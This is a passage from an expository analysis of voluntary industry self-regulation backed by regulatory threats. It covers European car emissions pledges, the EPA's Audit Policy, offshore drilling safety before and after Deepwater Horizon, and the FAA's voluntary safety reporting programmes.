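The finding about the threat is weaker than it looks. Brouhle and colleagues measured the threat partly by the change in the share of a plant's emissions that the proposed rules would have covered. A plant that cut those chemicals for any reason, such as switching to a cheaper solvent, would tend to reduce both this share and its total emissions, even if its managers had never heard of the proposal.

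The EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule in 2003 because it had calculated that the rule would close half of the shops that do this work for other manufacturers. There is no sign that the industry's voluntary cuts persuaded the agency. Until then, the threat of regulation was apparently believable enough to matter, although the EPA would have struggled to impose such a severe rule.

### The European car makers' promise

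European governments relied more heavily on a voluntary standard. In the mid-1990s, they wanted to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre to 120 by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association, which represented the main car makers, promised to reach 140 grams by 2008. Its Japanese and Korean counterparts accepted the same target for 2009.

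In a formal recommendation in 1999, the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, said it intended to propose legislation if the European manufacturers missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it. The threat was purely collective, because the target applied to the average of all the cars the association's members sold, and no manufacturer had its own target. A company with a tenth of the market that cut its cars' emissions by 10 grams would lower the average by only one gram, but would pay the full cost of the improvement.

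The industry met an interim goal for 2003, and by 2004 new cars emitted an average of about 163 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. This was 23 grams less than nine years earlier, and manufacturers had four years to cut another 23 grams. Much of the progress came from diesel engines, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than petrol engines. The share of new cars with diesel engines rose from less than a quarter in 1995 to about half by 2007. But buyers were also choosing heavier and more powerful cars, which cancelled part of the gain.

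In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss the target and announced that it would propose a law. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams, so the industry achieved roughly 70% of the reduction it had promised.

### A law ten years later

The European Union adopted the law in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, which applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. Each manufacturer now had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and a manufacturer that missed its target paid a fine for each car it sold. Until 2018 the fine was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram, so a manufacturer that missed by 10 grams would have owed €710 a car.

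In 1998, however, a fine that could first apply in 2012 was fourteen years away. To a company that discounts future costs at 8% a year, €100 million due in fourteen years is equivalent to only about €34 million today. The manufacturers also could not be sure that a law would pass, because the Commission could only propose one. The European Parliament and national governments had to approve it, and some of those governments had large car industries to protect. The legal scholar Guy Halfteck argued in *Legislative Threats* (2008) that a threat to legislate can regulate an industry without any law, but only through what the industry expects to happen.

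The law also imposed no penalty for missing the 2008 target. A manufacturer that had done little since 1998 kept the money it had saved and then faced the same rules as its competitors. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies have to make binding cuts before citizens decide not to lobby for a law, whereas the European manufacturers obtained a ten-year delay in return for a promise. Böhringer and Rutherford note that voluntary agreements of this kind had also led several developed countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes, so the delay may have affected other laws too.

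The threat still had some effect. Emissions fell throughout the period, and Héritier and Eckert found that even a weak threat helped companies in the European paper and PVC industries carry out their promises. In the car industry, a weak threat may have been enough to encourage changes that customers would accept anyway, such as diesel engines that saved them fuel, but not to make manufacturers sell smaller or less powerful cars, which would have reduced their profits.

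Emissions fell faster once a law was on its way. The official average fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, then by nearly 5 grams a year until 2015. It reached about 140 grams in 2010, two years after the voluntary deadline but two years before the first fines, and about 120 grams in 2015. The law was probably an important cause, but the recession and new national taxes on high-emission models also encouraged people to buy smaller cars.

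The official figures also came from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared them with drivers' records of fuel use and estimated that real emissions exceeded the official ones by less than 10% in 2001 but by about 40% in 2015. The official average fell by about 30% between those years, but emissions on the road fell by closer to 10%. Most of the gap opened after 2008, when each gram measured in the test had begun to cost money and manufacturers had more to gain from cars that performed well in the laboratory.

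## Inspections compared with explicit threats: evidence from American air pollution rules

The European Commission threatened a whole industry with a new law, whereas the US EPA can threaten a single company under existing laws. Since the 1990s, the EPA has also asked companies to police themselves. Some promised to do so after a warning and others without one, so researchers could compare how well the two groups kept their promises.

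### What the Audit Policy offers

The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), usually called the Audit Policy, reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Civil penalties under American environmental law generally have two parts. One takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes it according to how serious the violation was. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions avoids the punitive part, and the EPA generally will not recommend criminal prosecution. A company that meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or similar procedure gets 75% off the punitive part. In both cases the EPA can collect the savings, so that a company cannot undercut its competitors by putting off the cost of compliance.

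The company must report the violation before an inspection begins, an employee informs the agency or a third party sues. It originally had to do so within ten days of discovering the violation, but the EPA's revised *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) extended the deadline to 21 days. It usually has 60 days to correct the problem. The EPA does not reduce penalties for repeat violations or for those that caused serious harm.

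The company must also agree in writing to take steps to prevent the violation from recurring, which may include better auditing. This promise makes the policy a form of self-regulation. Auditing is generally voluntary, although the pollution rules are compulsory.

Disclosure can save a company money. Suppose a company saved $100,000 by delaying a filter, and the punitive part of the penalty would be $400,000. The company will now fit the filter whether or not it discloses the delay.

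| | Cost of disclosing | Disclosure pays if the chance of being caught is above |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | $500,000 | Never |
| 75% discount | $200,000 | 40% |
| 100% discount | $100,000 | 20% |

The discount therefore works only if the company thinks it might be caught. The EPA cited a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse in which more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. More than half of the respondents said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties.

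### Who comes forward

*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 plants and other facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Many were paperwork violations, such as failing to report toxic emissions or to label hazardous materials properly. Others were more serious, such as shipping hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failing to install legally required pollution controls. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, argued that companies mostly disclosed minor violations. That would make sense if companies think it isn't worth disclosing serious ones, which cost more to admit and may not qualify for the discount.

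The EPA ran what it called compliance incentive programmes, in which it wrote to companies in selected industries, urging them to audit themselves and warning that they were more likely to be inspected if they did not. In a letter to small steel mills, it described the policy as a chance to comply "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections of minimills".

These warnings worked, at least in the short run. Michael Toffel, of Harvard Business School, and Jodi Short, a legal scholar and sociologist, report from their 2008 journal article that plants were more likely to disclose a violation if the EPA had targeted them through one of these programmes, if inspectors had visited recently, or if they had faced an enforcement action. They also cite a study by Stretesky and Gabriel, which found that companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to report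 their own violations of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

In the example, if a letter raises the company's estimate of its chance of being caught from 10% to 30%, the expected cost of staying silent rises from $50,000 to $150,000. Disclosure, which costs $100,000, then becomes the cheaper choice.

### Who keeps the promise

The EPA can verify an admission of a past violation more easily than a promise to keep auditing. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when such promises lead to real improvement. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on hundreds of industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. The data begin before the Audit Policy took effect and cover both how the plants managed compliance and how well they complied.

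Plants were more likely to keep their promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it. This is a serious limitation, because regulators would most like to reform those plants.

*Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article about the research that includes an interview with Short, says that threats decrease compliance. But it also says that companies that began to police themselves only after the EPA threatened punishment "did not improve compliance outcomes". The published abstract supports only this second, weaker claim. According to Short, requiring a company to audit itself as part of an enforcement settlement, which has become common in many fields, did not help either.

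Together with the earlier research, the result means that an explicit threat can get a company to make a promise without getting it to keep that promise. Philadelphia Electric had done much the same at Peach Bottom, where it answered repeated criticism with improvement programmes that did not change how the plant ran. Warning letters are one of the lower steps of the enforcement pyramid. If Short and Toffel are right, a regulator that gets a promise at that step needs to check later that the company has kept it.

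### Why a warning might weaken a promise

Short and Toffel explain their findings partly through what they call normative motivation, the wish to comply because it is right. Psychologists and economists call it "crowding out" when an outside reward or punishment weakens such a motive. A manager who chooses to audit a plant may see it as a matter of honesty. If the EPA threatens the plant first, the manager may instead ask how little will satisfy the agency. Short told the magazine that coercion turns self-regulation into "a cat-and-mouse game", and that voluntary regulation cannot last without some motive other than calculation.

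In the same article, James Salzman, a law professor who had been an environmental manager at S.C. Johnson, wrote that an audit needs the support of senior managers, because they control the budget and can make other departments cooperate. He thought they were more likely to support one if the idea came from within the company.

Inspections could have a different effect because they give a company's compliance staff a reason to ask for money and attention. Ayres and Braithwaite noticed something similar among safety departments that exaggerated the regulator's power. An environmental manager who can say an inspector may visit next month has a stronger case for fixing a valve this week. Regular inspections renew that case year after year, unlike a single letter.

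Inspections also reassure a company that its competitors are not saving money by cheating. Chester Bowles estimated that most firms need some such reassurance before they will comply.

### Other explanations

The companies that volunteered may already have differed from those that responded to an EPA letter. The EPA sent its letters to industries it wanted to examine more closely, rather than at random, and a company that responded only after a letter had, by definition, not come forward earlier. The volunteers probably included more managers who already cared about compliance. Compliance records can show some of this difference, but they cannot fully measure managers' attitudes. A regulator could test the effect of the warning itself by sending letters to a random half of the companies on its list and following both halves for several years.

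Financial incentives alone could also explain why warned companies relaxed. The letters threatened more inspections for companies that did *not* take part, so a company could remove much of the threat by disclosing a violation. Suppose its chance of being caught then returned to 10%. A future penalty of $500,000 would have an expected cost of $50,000, so a company that considers only money would not spend $80,000 on audits to avoid it. It would have made the same calculation before the letter, so the threat need not have destroyed any moral motive. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to keep inspecting the companies that disclosed, whereas if the threat crowded out moral motives, that would be a reason to avoid making it.

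The finding about inspections is probably more reliable. More frequent inspections should uncover more violations, which would tend to make heavily inspected plants look worse. These plants still kept their promises better, which suggests that the effect is real, though regulators do not choose which plants to inspect at random either.

Still, inspections carry an implicit threat, because managers know that an inspector who finds a violation of the Clean Air Act can start a process that ends in a fine. In terms of the inequality, frequent inspections raise *d*, the chance of detection, while *p* and *F*, the chance and cost of the regulator's sanction, still apply. The study therefore compares an implicit threat, backed by frequent inspections, with an explicit one. It gives no reason to think that inspectors without legal powers would have had the same effect. Short and Toffel concluded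 that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

The plants had also promised to look for breaches of existing law, so an inspector could later cite any breach that the company had missed or hidden. With a purely voluntary standard, an inspector might find that a company had broken its promise but have no violation to punish. The NRC is often in this position when a nuclear plant meets the regulations but falls short of INPO's standards. Inspections could therefore have a much weaker effect on compliance with voluntary standards, unless the government has made the promise enforceable.

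Evidence from another industry suggests that the inspectors do not have to be government employees. In the 1990s the US Department of Labor encouraged clothing companies to monitor the Los Angeles workshops that sewed for them. The companies and the monitors they hired carried out more than 10,000 audits in 1998, ten times the number of government inspections. Toffel and Short cite one study that found the monitoring erratic, and another that found fewer and less serious minimum-wage violations in the workshops that buyers monitored. But the minimum wage is also a legal requirement, and a workshop that displeased its buyer could lose its orders.

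### Fewer inspections as a reward

The EPA said self-auditing did not replace its inspections. But the agency needed companies to believe that disclosing violations would not attract unwelcome attention, and an official told one of the researchers in 2004 that it had to avoid seeming to pick on participants. In practice, companies that disclosed received fewer inspections. This "inspection holiday" saved them staff time and lowered the chance that anyone would find their other violations.

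Such a reward could undermine the policy if inspections are what makes companies keep their promises. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators were fairly selective in giving it. On average, plants that committed to self-policing had fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were strong among plants with clean records, but they found no evidence of either among plants with poor records.

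Abnormal releases are a useful measure here because they depend less on the inspector's attitude than recorded violations do. A friendly inspector might record fewer violations at a plant that had reported its own violations. The final version, also called *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reported that both compliance and environmental performance had improved, and concluded that the reduction in enforcement seemed justified.

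Disclosing a violation is informative to a regulator partly because it places a greater burden on the company than most voluntary gestures do. Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something that others cannot see directly, and a signal is reliable only if it is too burdensome to fake. A company could join WasteWise, an EPA recycling and waste programme, by filling in a short online form. Responsible Care membership was also easy to fake in its early years, because nobody verified what members reported. A company that admits a violation, by contrast, gives the regulator evidence against itself. But a company that discloses only because it expects to be caught sends a much weaker signal, which is another possible reason why promises made under threat proved less reliable.

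The results for the Audit Policy are more favourable than those for most voluntary environmental programmes. Toffel and Short cite a review of many such programmes that found participants did no better than non-participants. The Audit Policy may have had better results because it operates alongside inspections and fines for the same conduct.

Other research suggests that the size of the reward matters. Some American states went further than the EPA and gave companies a legal privilege to keep audit reports secret, or immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed. The EPA opposed privilege because it thought secrecy would undermine public trust and make violations harder to prove. Guerrero and Innes compared industries in different states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently by encouraging audits. Broad immunity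 increased both pollution and government inspections, because companies had less reason to prevent violations. The finding on privilege goes against the EPA's position and fits INPO's argument that people are more candid in confidence.

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2026) give a similar warning about discounts in a theoretical paper, *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*. They show that where deterrence is weak, lower penalties for companies that report themselves or run compliance programmes can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. The EPA's right to recover what a company saved through a violation limits this risk but does not remove it, because the company can keep those savings if it never discloses the violation and nobody finds it.

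### More self-auditing, less inspection

The Audit Policy remains in force, and the EPA now handles most disclosures through an online system. In a December 2025 memorandum, its enforcement office told staff to adopt a "Compliance First" approach, which favours quick cooperation over long enforcement cases. The law firm Butler Snow, in *EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity For Regulated Entities* (2026), described the Audit Policy as the main tool the memorandum promoted and advised companies in Tennessee to use it. Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026) explains that inspectors must first ask how a company can comply most efficiently, though the agency can still bring formal cases.

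Inspections have apparently fallen at the same time. The New Republic's *The Quiet Way Trump Has Made Life Easier for Polluters* reports that the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a watchdog group, used the EPA's own data to calculate that air pollution and waste inspections fell by 14% in 2025. The EPA's press secretary disputed this and said that forthcoming figures would show strong enforcement. National Law Review's *EPA's Revised National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives* (2026) calls the situation "more nuanced" than a retreat and notes that the agency opened about as many criminal investigations as the year before. It also describes a March 2025 instruction that enforcement must not shut down any stage of energy production unless there is an imminent and substantial threat to health, which largely shields energy companies from the most severe sanction.

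Based on Short and Toffel's results, a less threatening agency may receive more sincere promises, but companies will be less likely to keep them if inspectors seldom visit. Companies may also disclose less. If the chance of being caught falls in proportion to inspections, a 14% cut in inspections lowers a 22% chance to about 19%, and the company in the earlier example would save money by keeping quiet.

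## Offshore oil before and after Deepwater Horizon

Before 2010, the American offshore oil industry wrote many of the rules that inspectors could cite companies for breaking. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association and chief lobbyist, published standards for drilling equipment and practices. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the branch of the Interior Department that oversaw drilling in federal waters, adopted many of these standards as regulations.

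On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. The explosion killed 11 people, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. It traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, but thought the mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry.

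### A regulator that relied on the industry

The MMS had good reason to use API's standards, because the industry's engineers knew far more about drilling than MMS staff did. But people in the industry told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. Regulations based on such standards required little that companies were not already doing.

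Some of the most dangerous steps had no meaningful rules. The Macondo crew relied on cement to keep oil and gas out of the well. Crews check such a seal with a negative-pressure test, in which they lower the pressure inside the well and watch whether anything flows in. Federal regulations did not cover this test and included almost nothing useful about cement. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), no official had to review the test results before work continued, although a review might have shown that the well was not sealed.

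When dangerous conduct breaks no rule, *p* in the earlier inequality, the chance that the regulator acts on what an audit finds, is close to zero, even though MMS inspectors could shut down a rig. Missing rules could also reduce a company's legal liability. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limited an offshore operator's liability for damages to $75 million on top of clean-up costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a relevant regulation.

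The chance of detection, *d*, was low too. The number of producing deepwater wells in the Gulf grew from 65 in 1985 to more than 600 in 2009, but the MMS had 55 inspectors in 1985 and only 58 about twenty years later. It had about one inspector for every 54 facilities in the Gulf, compared with one for every five in the Pacific.

The MMS also collected the government's revenue from drilling, which gave it a reason to keep the oil flowing. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that some employees had accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with people from companies they regulated. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, delivered to Congress, describes two former MMS directors who went on to lead the offshore industry's trade association, one of them about 14 months after leaving the agency. These are signs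 of capture, but even an honest MMS would have posed little threat to companies because it lacked the rules and expertise to challenge their plans.

### The safety rule that took 19 years

In 1991 the MMS proposed that every operator have a safety management programme, with written procedures for identifying hazards, controlling changes to a plan, training workers and investigating accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that some companies asked the MMS to wait for a voluntary standard that API was preparing. The MMS agreed, helped to write the standard, and asked operators to follow it. Most of its provisions were worded as recommendations ("should") rather than requirements ("shall").

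The MMS said in 1994 that it would watch companies' progress for two years. After surveys with API in 1995 and 1996, it announced that operators were "well on their way" and put off deciding whether to make the programmes compulsory. It did not return to the question until 2006, when it published a study of 310 incidents, which had killed 13 people and injured 97. Most of the incidents involved weaknesses in hazard analysis, management of change, equipment maintenance or operating procedures, all of which the voluntary standard covered.

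API resisted a compulsory rule for years. In September 2009 the Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group that included BP, compared the proposed rule to a hurricane, saying both disrupted operations and were costly to recover from. It argued that voluntary programmes already worked and that the industry's safety record was improving. The Macondo well blew out seven months later, and in October 2010 the Interior Department made API's standard compulsory.

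The first audits under the new rule undermined the industry's argument that its voluntary programmes were a reason not to regulate. The regulator found that the rule had prompted some companies to try to create a formal safety management system for the first time. API had published its standard in 1993, so these companies had operated without such a system for most of two decades while the industry made that argument.

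The oil industry, like the European car makers, obtained its delay with a non-binding promise. A company that ignored the voluntary standard saved the cost of compliance, and each postponement gave it more reason to think the MMS would never act.

### Deaths in American and European waters

European regulators had changed their approach sooner. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a "safety case", in which a company shows the regulator how it has identified an installation's major hazards and will control them. In Norway, a company needs the Petroleum Safety Authority's consent before it begins drilling, and the authority withholds consent if it thinks the company lacks the necessary expertise.

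The oil spill commission reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in US waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in Europe. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so the commission thought the difference came from culture and regulation rather than the nature of the work.

This comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about blowouts. It covers only six years, and a single bad accident can change a rate based on so few deaths. The figures came from industry associations and an international forum of regulators. The MMS acknowledged in 2003 that it could not calculate injury rates itself without data on hours worked. Europe also differed in ways other than the safety case; for example, Britain and Norway gave workers a formal role in safety decisions.

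Worker deaths and injuries also don't measure the risk of a disaster, because a company can prevent falls and crushed fingers without doing much to prevent explosions. BP stated that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but during that period an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people.

### The proposal for an oil industry institute

After the spill, the government halted all deepwater drilling, even on rigs unconnected to BP's well. One offshore company's accident could now stop work at the others, much as it could among nuclear operators. In January 2011 the presidential commission on the spill proposed that offshore companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body.

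The commission wanted the institute to supplement a stronger government regulator, not replace it, and gave two warnings from other industries. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The banks failed to prepare for a sharp fall in house prices, and in 2008 the agency's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". In the second case, electric utilities offered a voluntary plan for managing coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, and the EPA stepped back from regulation. In 2008 a dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In both cases the government reduced its role because the industry had promised to manage the problem, though neither case proves that regulation would have prevented the disaster.

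The commission thought oil companies had as much reason as nuclear operators to police one another, and plenty of money to do it. They also had expertise the government could not match on civil service salaries. The government had even more power over offshore drilling than over nuclear plants, because it owned the oil and gas under the seabed. The commission called drilling there "a privilege to be earned, not a private right to be exercised". The government could therefore refuse to lease the seabed to any company that did not join the institute.

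But the commission also saw differences that would make INPO hard to copy:

| | Nuclear operators | Offshore oil companies |
|---|---|---|
| Places to inspect | 66 fixed sites | Many platforms, and rigs that move from well to well |
| Technology | A small number of known designs | Varied and changing quickly |
| Companies | 26 utilities | Global oil companies, small independents and their contractors |
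| Trade secrets | Few | Valuable drilling technology |

Michael Bromwich, who led the agency that first replaced the MMS, warned that companies might not want competitors to see their confidential technology. This is a serious problem for an institute like INPO, which borrows many of its inspectors from other members. Executives also needed assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The commission suggested that the institute begin with the riskiest wells and protect confidential information, but left the industry to work out how.

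The commission insisted most firmly that the institute be separate from API, arguing that the public would not trust an inspector that belonged to a lobbying organisation with a record of opposing safety rules. The institute's staff would carry out inspections with experts on loan from companies, and each company might have to report its scores to its board and insurers.

### What the industry and the government built

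The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but made it part of the American Petroleum Institute. The government meanwhile abolished the Minerals Management Service and divided its work among three offices, one each for safety, leasing and revenue. The safety office, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, took over the new safety management rule.

At first a company could use its own qualified staff to audit its safety programme. A revision that took effect in June 2013 required independent auditors accredited by an approved body. As of 2016 the bureau had approved only one such body, the Center for Offshore Safety. An auditor must send the bureau a plan 30 days before an audit, and the bureau can change the list of facilities the auditor will visit. The auditor then reports any deficiencies to the bureau, and the company must explain how it will correct them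 and who will be responsible.

The centre is much weaker than INPO. INPO inspects and grades the operators themselves and is backed by the industry's insurer, while the centre has formal power over the auditors but not the oil companies. A company can drill without joining the centre because the government never made membership a condition of its leases, though the commission had suggested it could.

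Offshore audits, however, are more likely than INPO's reviews of nuclear plants to lead to government action, provided that the auditors find the important problems. Offshore audit reports go to the regulator, which has legal authority to check that companies have corrected the problems, whereas government inspectors may read INPO's reports but not act on them.

When the bureau reviewed the first round of audits in 2014, it found that the questions focused on whether companies complied with the rule rather than whether they had reduced their risks. Some reports were little more than completed checklists. One auditing firm complained in 2015 that standards varied and that other auditors were inspecting facilities that were not operating. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that no law required auditors to be independent and consistent, and warned that the process could become ineffective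 self-regulation if the bureau did not check their work.

The bureau's director, James Watson, explained in 2012 that it did not approve companies' safety programmes because it did not want the industry to rely on the government to manage them. This concern has some merit, since a company might treat approval as proof that its programme was good enough. But the board replied that a review gives the regulator a chance to challenge a company's assumptions before an accident happens. British regulators use outside audits to supplement their own inspections rather than replace them.

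The arrangement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation", except that the government does not approve each company's rules. The offshore rule also sets no target for how far a company must reduce its risks. The company therefore largely decides which risks are unacceptable, and the bureau has little basis for disagreeing.

### Whether drilling became safer

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council welcomed the safety management rule as a first step. The Chemical Safety Board was more critical in 2016, concluding that the rule did not give the bureau an adequate way to prevent major accidents and that a culture of minimal compliance persisted in the Gulf. Both judgements rest mainly on the rule's design and the first audits, rather than on a measured change in accidents.

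Such a change would be hard to measure. The rule applied to all operators at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and other reforms came in during the same years. The absence of another spill as large in the Gulf since 2010 is also weak evidence that drilling has become safer. The previous spill on a comparable scale was at Mexico's Ixtoc well in 1979, 31 years before Macondo. If drilling were no safer and such spills still happened at random once every 31 years on average, there would be almost a 60% chance of none between April 2010 and the end of 2026.

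Smaller failures are more informative because they happen more often. Between 1996 and 2009, companies in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control, or between five and six a year, in which oil or gas flowed where it should not. In late 2015 the bureau began testing a system that would direct more inspections to riskier facilities. About four-fifths of incidents occurred at one-fifth of facilities, though this may partly be because those facilities were larger and busier.

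Inspectors do use severe penalties. Government data reported by Bud's Offshore Energy (2026), a blog by a former MMS official, show that inspectors issued 1,005 citations during 1,280 facility inspections in the Gulf between January and 21 July 2026. Of these, 653 were warnings, 296 ordered the company to shut down a piece of equipment, and 56 ordered it to shut down a whole facility. That is about one facility shutdown order for every 23 inspections, whereas such orders are rare in the nuclear industry.

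Citations per inspection rose from 0.57 in 2023 to 0.785 in 2026. Companies may have become less careful, or inspectors may have become stricter or visited riskier facilities. The figures are not enough to determine why the rate rose, but they show that routine compliance still depends on government inspectors.

### Changing rules and a smaller regulator

The government's rules have changed with the party in power. In 2015 the bureau proposed new requirements for controlling wells and for blowout preventers, the large valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. It completed the rule in 2016, the first Trump administration loosened parts of it in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in 2023. Bracewell's *BOEM Proposes To Loosen Supplemental Financial Assurance Requirements* (2026) describes a similar "pendulum swing" in how much financial security companies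 must provide for dismantling old platforms.

These reversals probably weaken the collective threat. A company that expects the next administration to repeal a strict rule has less reason to prevent it. But a company that builds equipment to last for decades may keep to the stricter standard in case the rule returns.

In July 2026 the Interior Department reunited leasing and safety in a single agency, the Marine Minerals Administration. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that companies' operational failures, rather than the MMS's structure, were the main cause of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Revenue collection remains separate, and the document says that the safety reforms made since 2010 are still in force.

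The commission concluded that combining leasing with safety weakened the MMS and made it more vulnerable to outside pressure. It also blamed the companies for the blowout, but that does not settle whether a regulator concerned only with safety would have been more likely to stop them. Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, interviewed Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years. He said that when safety had its own bureau, a safety official automatically attended regular meetings with the department's leaders, who had previously discussed offshore safety mostly after something went wrong. He thought a combined agency could still give safety priority if its managers wanted to.

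The new agency also has fewer staff. The two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time employees under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the Trump administration has proposed cutting that to 874. Meanwhile, a 2025 law requires more lease sales in the Gulf and off Alaska. The Interior Department reports that it still did about 11,980 oil and gas inspections in 2025, evidently using a broader definition than the blog's. But the top offshore safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left the office "below sustainable levels". After the comment made the news, the administration put the official on leave. Other staff may now be more reluctant to say that they cannot do their work.

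Senior Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to examine whether the merger removes the barrier between developing oil and policing its safety (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In April the Interior Department had promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" during the transition (Bud's Offshore Energy 2026, *update on the transition to the marine minerals administration*). Less than a month after creating the new agency, the department proposed to relax the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. It argued that the changes would remove unnecessary regulation (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). This was the administration's second attempt to ease these requirements (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

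## Aviation: penalties withheld in return for candour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American pilots, mechanics, airlines and aircraft manufacturers, and can fine them or suspend their licences for breaking its rules. It promises not to penalise some violations if the person or company responsible reports them. The EPA makes a similar offer to companies, but the FAA also makes it to individual employees. If a crew misreads a checklist and notices in time, an inspector may never find out unless the crew reports it.

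The FAA started its first voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, according to its *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Many airline employees now also use the newer Aviation Safety Action Program, in which an FAA inspector helps review the reports.

### From the report to the decision

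An airline sets up the programme by signing an agreement with the FAA and usually with a union. Any party can withdraw at any time. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a pilot, mechanic, flight attendant, dispatcher or ramp worker reports a safety problem, which may be the employee's own mistake, to the programme's manager. The report then goes to a committee made up of an airline manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector.

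The committee investigates, sometimes by interviewing the employee, and decides whether to accept the report. Since 2018 the law has presumed that a report is acceptable unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it. The members try to reach a decision all three can accept. If they cannot agree on a possible violation, the FAA inspector decides.

| What the committee finds | What happens |
|---|---|
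| An honest mistake | The FAA takes no action against the employee, who may have to retrain |
| Possible crime, drug or alcohol abuse, or deliberate falsification | The committee excludes the report, and the FAA can use all of it as evidence |
| A reckless or intentional violation, or one outside the employee's work | The committee excludes the report, and the FAA can use basic facts such as the date and flight number to start its own investigation |
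| The same mistake again, after earlier corrective action | The committee may exclude the report |

After the committee accepts a report, the employee who filed it can still lose protection if he or she does not complete the retraining, or if new evidence shows that the committee should have excluded the report. The airline cannot use an accepted report to discipline the employee, but it can act on what it learns independently.

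Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000, and the FAA has a 5% chance of discovering a mistake by other means. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of $1,000. Without protection, reporting the mistake would cost $20,000, so few pilots would do it. With protection, reporting takes a little time and removes most of the risk. The FAA gives up a penalty it would probably never have imposed and learns about a mistake it would probably have missed. But if the FAA never suspended anyone, pilots would have no reason to want the protection.

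In terms of the earlier inequality, the FAA lowers *p*, the chance that it punishes a violation it knows about, to raise *d*, the chance that it learns of one. This could make employees careless. The exclusions limit that risk because the FAA can still punish deliberate and reckless acts, which the threat of punishment is most likely to deter. Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful, since they are on the aircraft.

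The programme has less power over the airline. If reports reveal a problem with the company's procedures, the committee can recommend a change, but the airline may decline as long as the refusal and the reason for it are recorded in the programme's database.

### Airlines that report themselves, and the joint safety team

Under a separate programme, the FAA forgoes a penalty if an airline discloses its own violation, corrects it promptly and takes steps to prevent a repeat. An employee's report can prompt the airline's disclosure, which the FAA can accept even if it already knows about the violation from that report.

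The government and the industry also analyse accidents together. After two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, a presidential commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue this goal. The team studies the types of accident that kill the most people, ranks possible remedies by how much risk they would remove, and agrees which ones its members will adopt. It later began to use employees' reports and flight recorder data to look for dangers that had not yet caused an accident.

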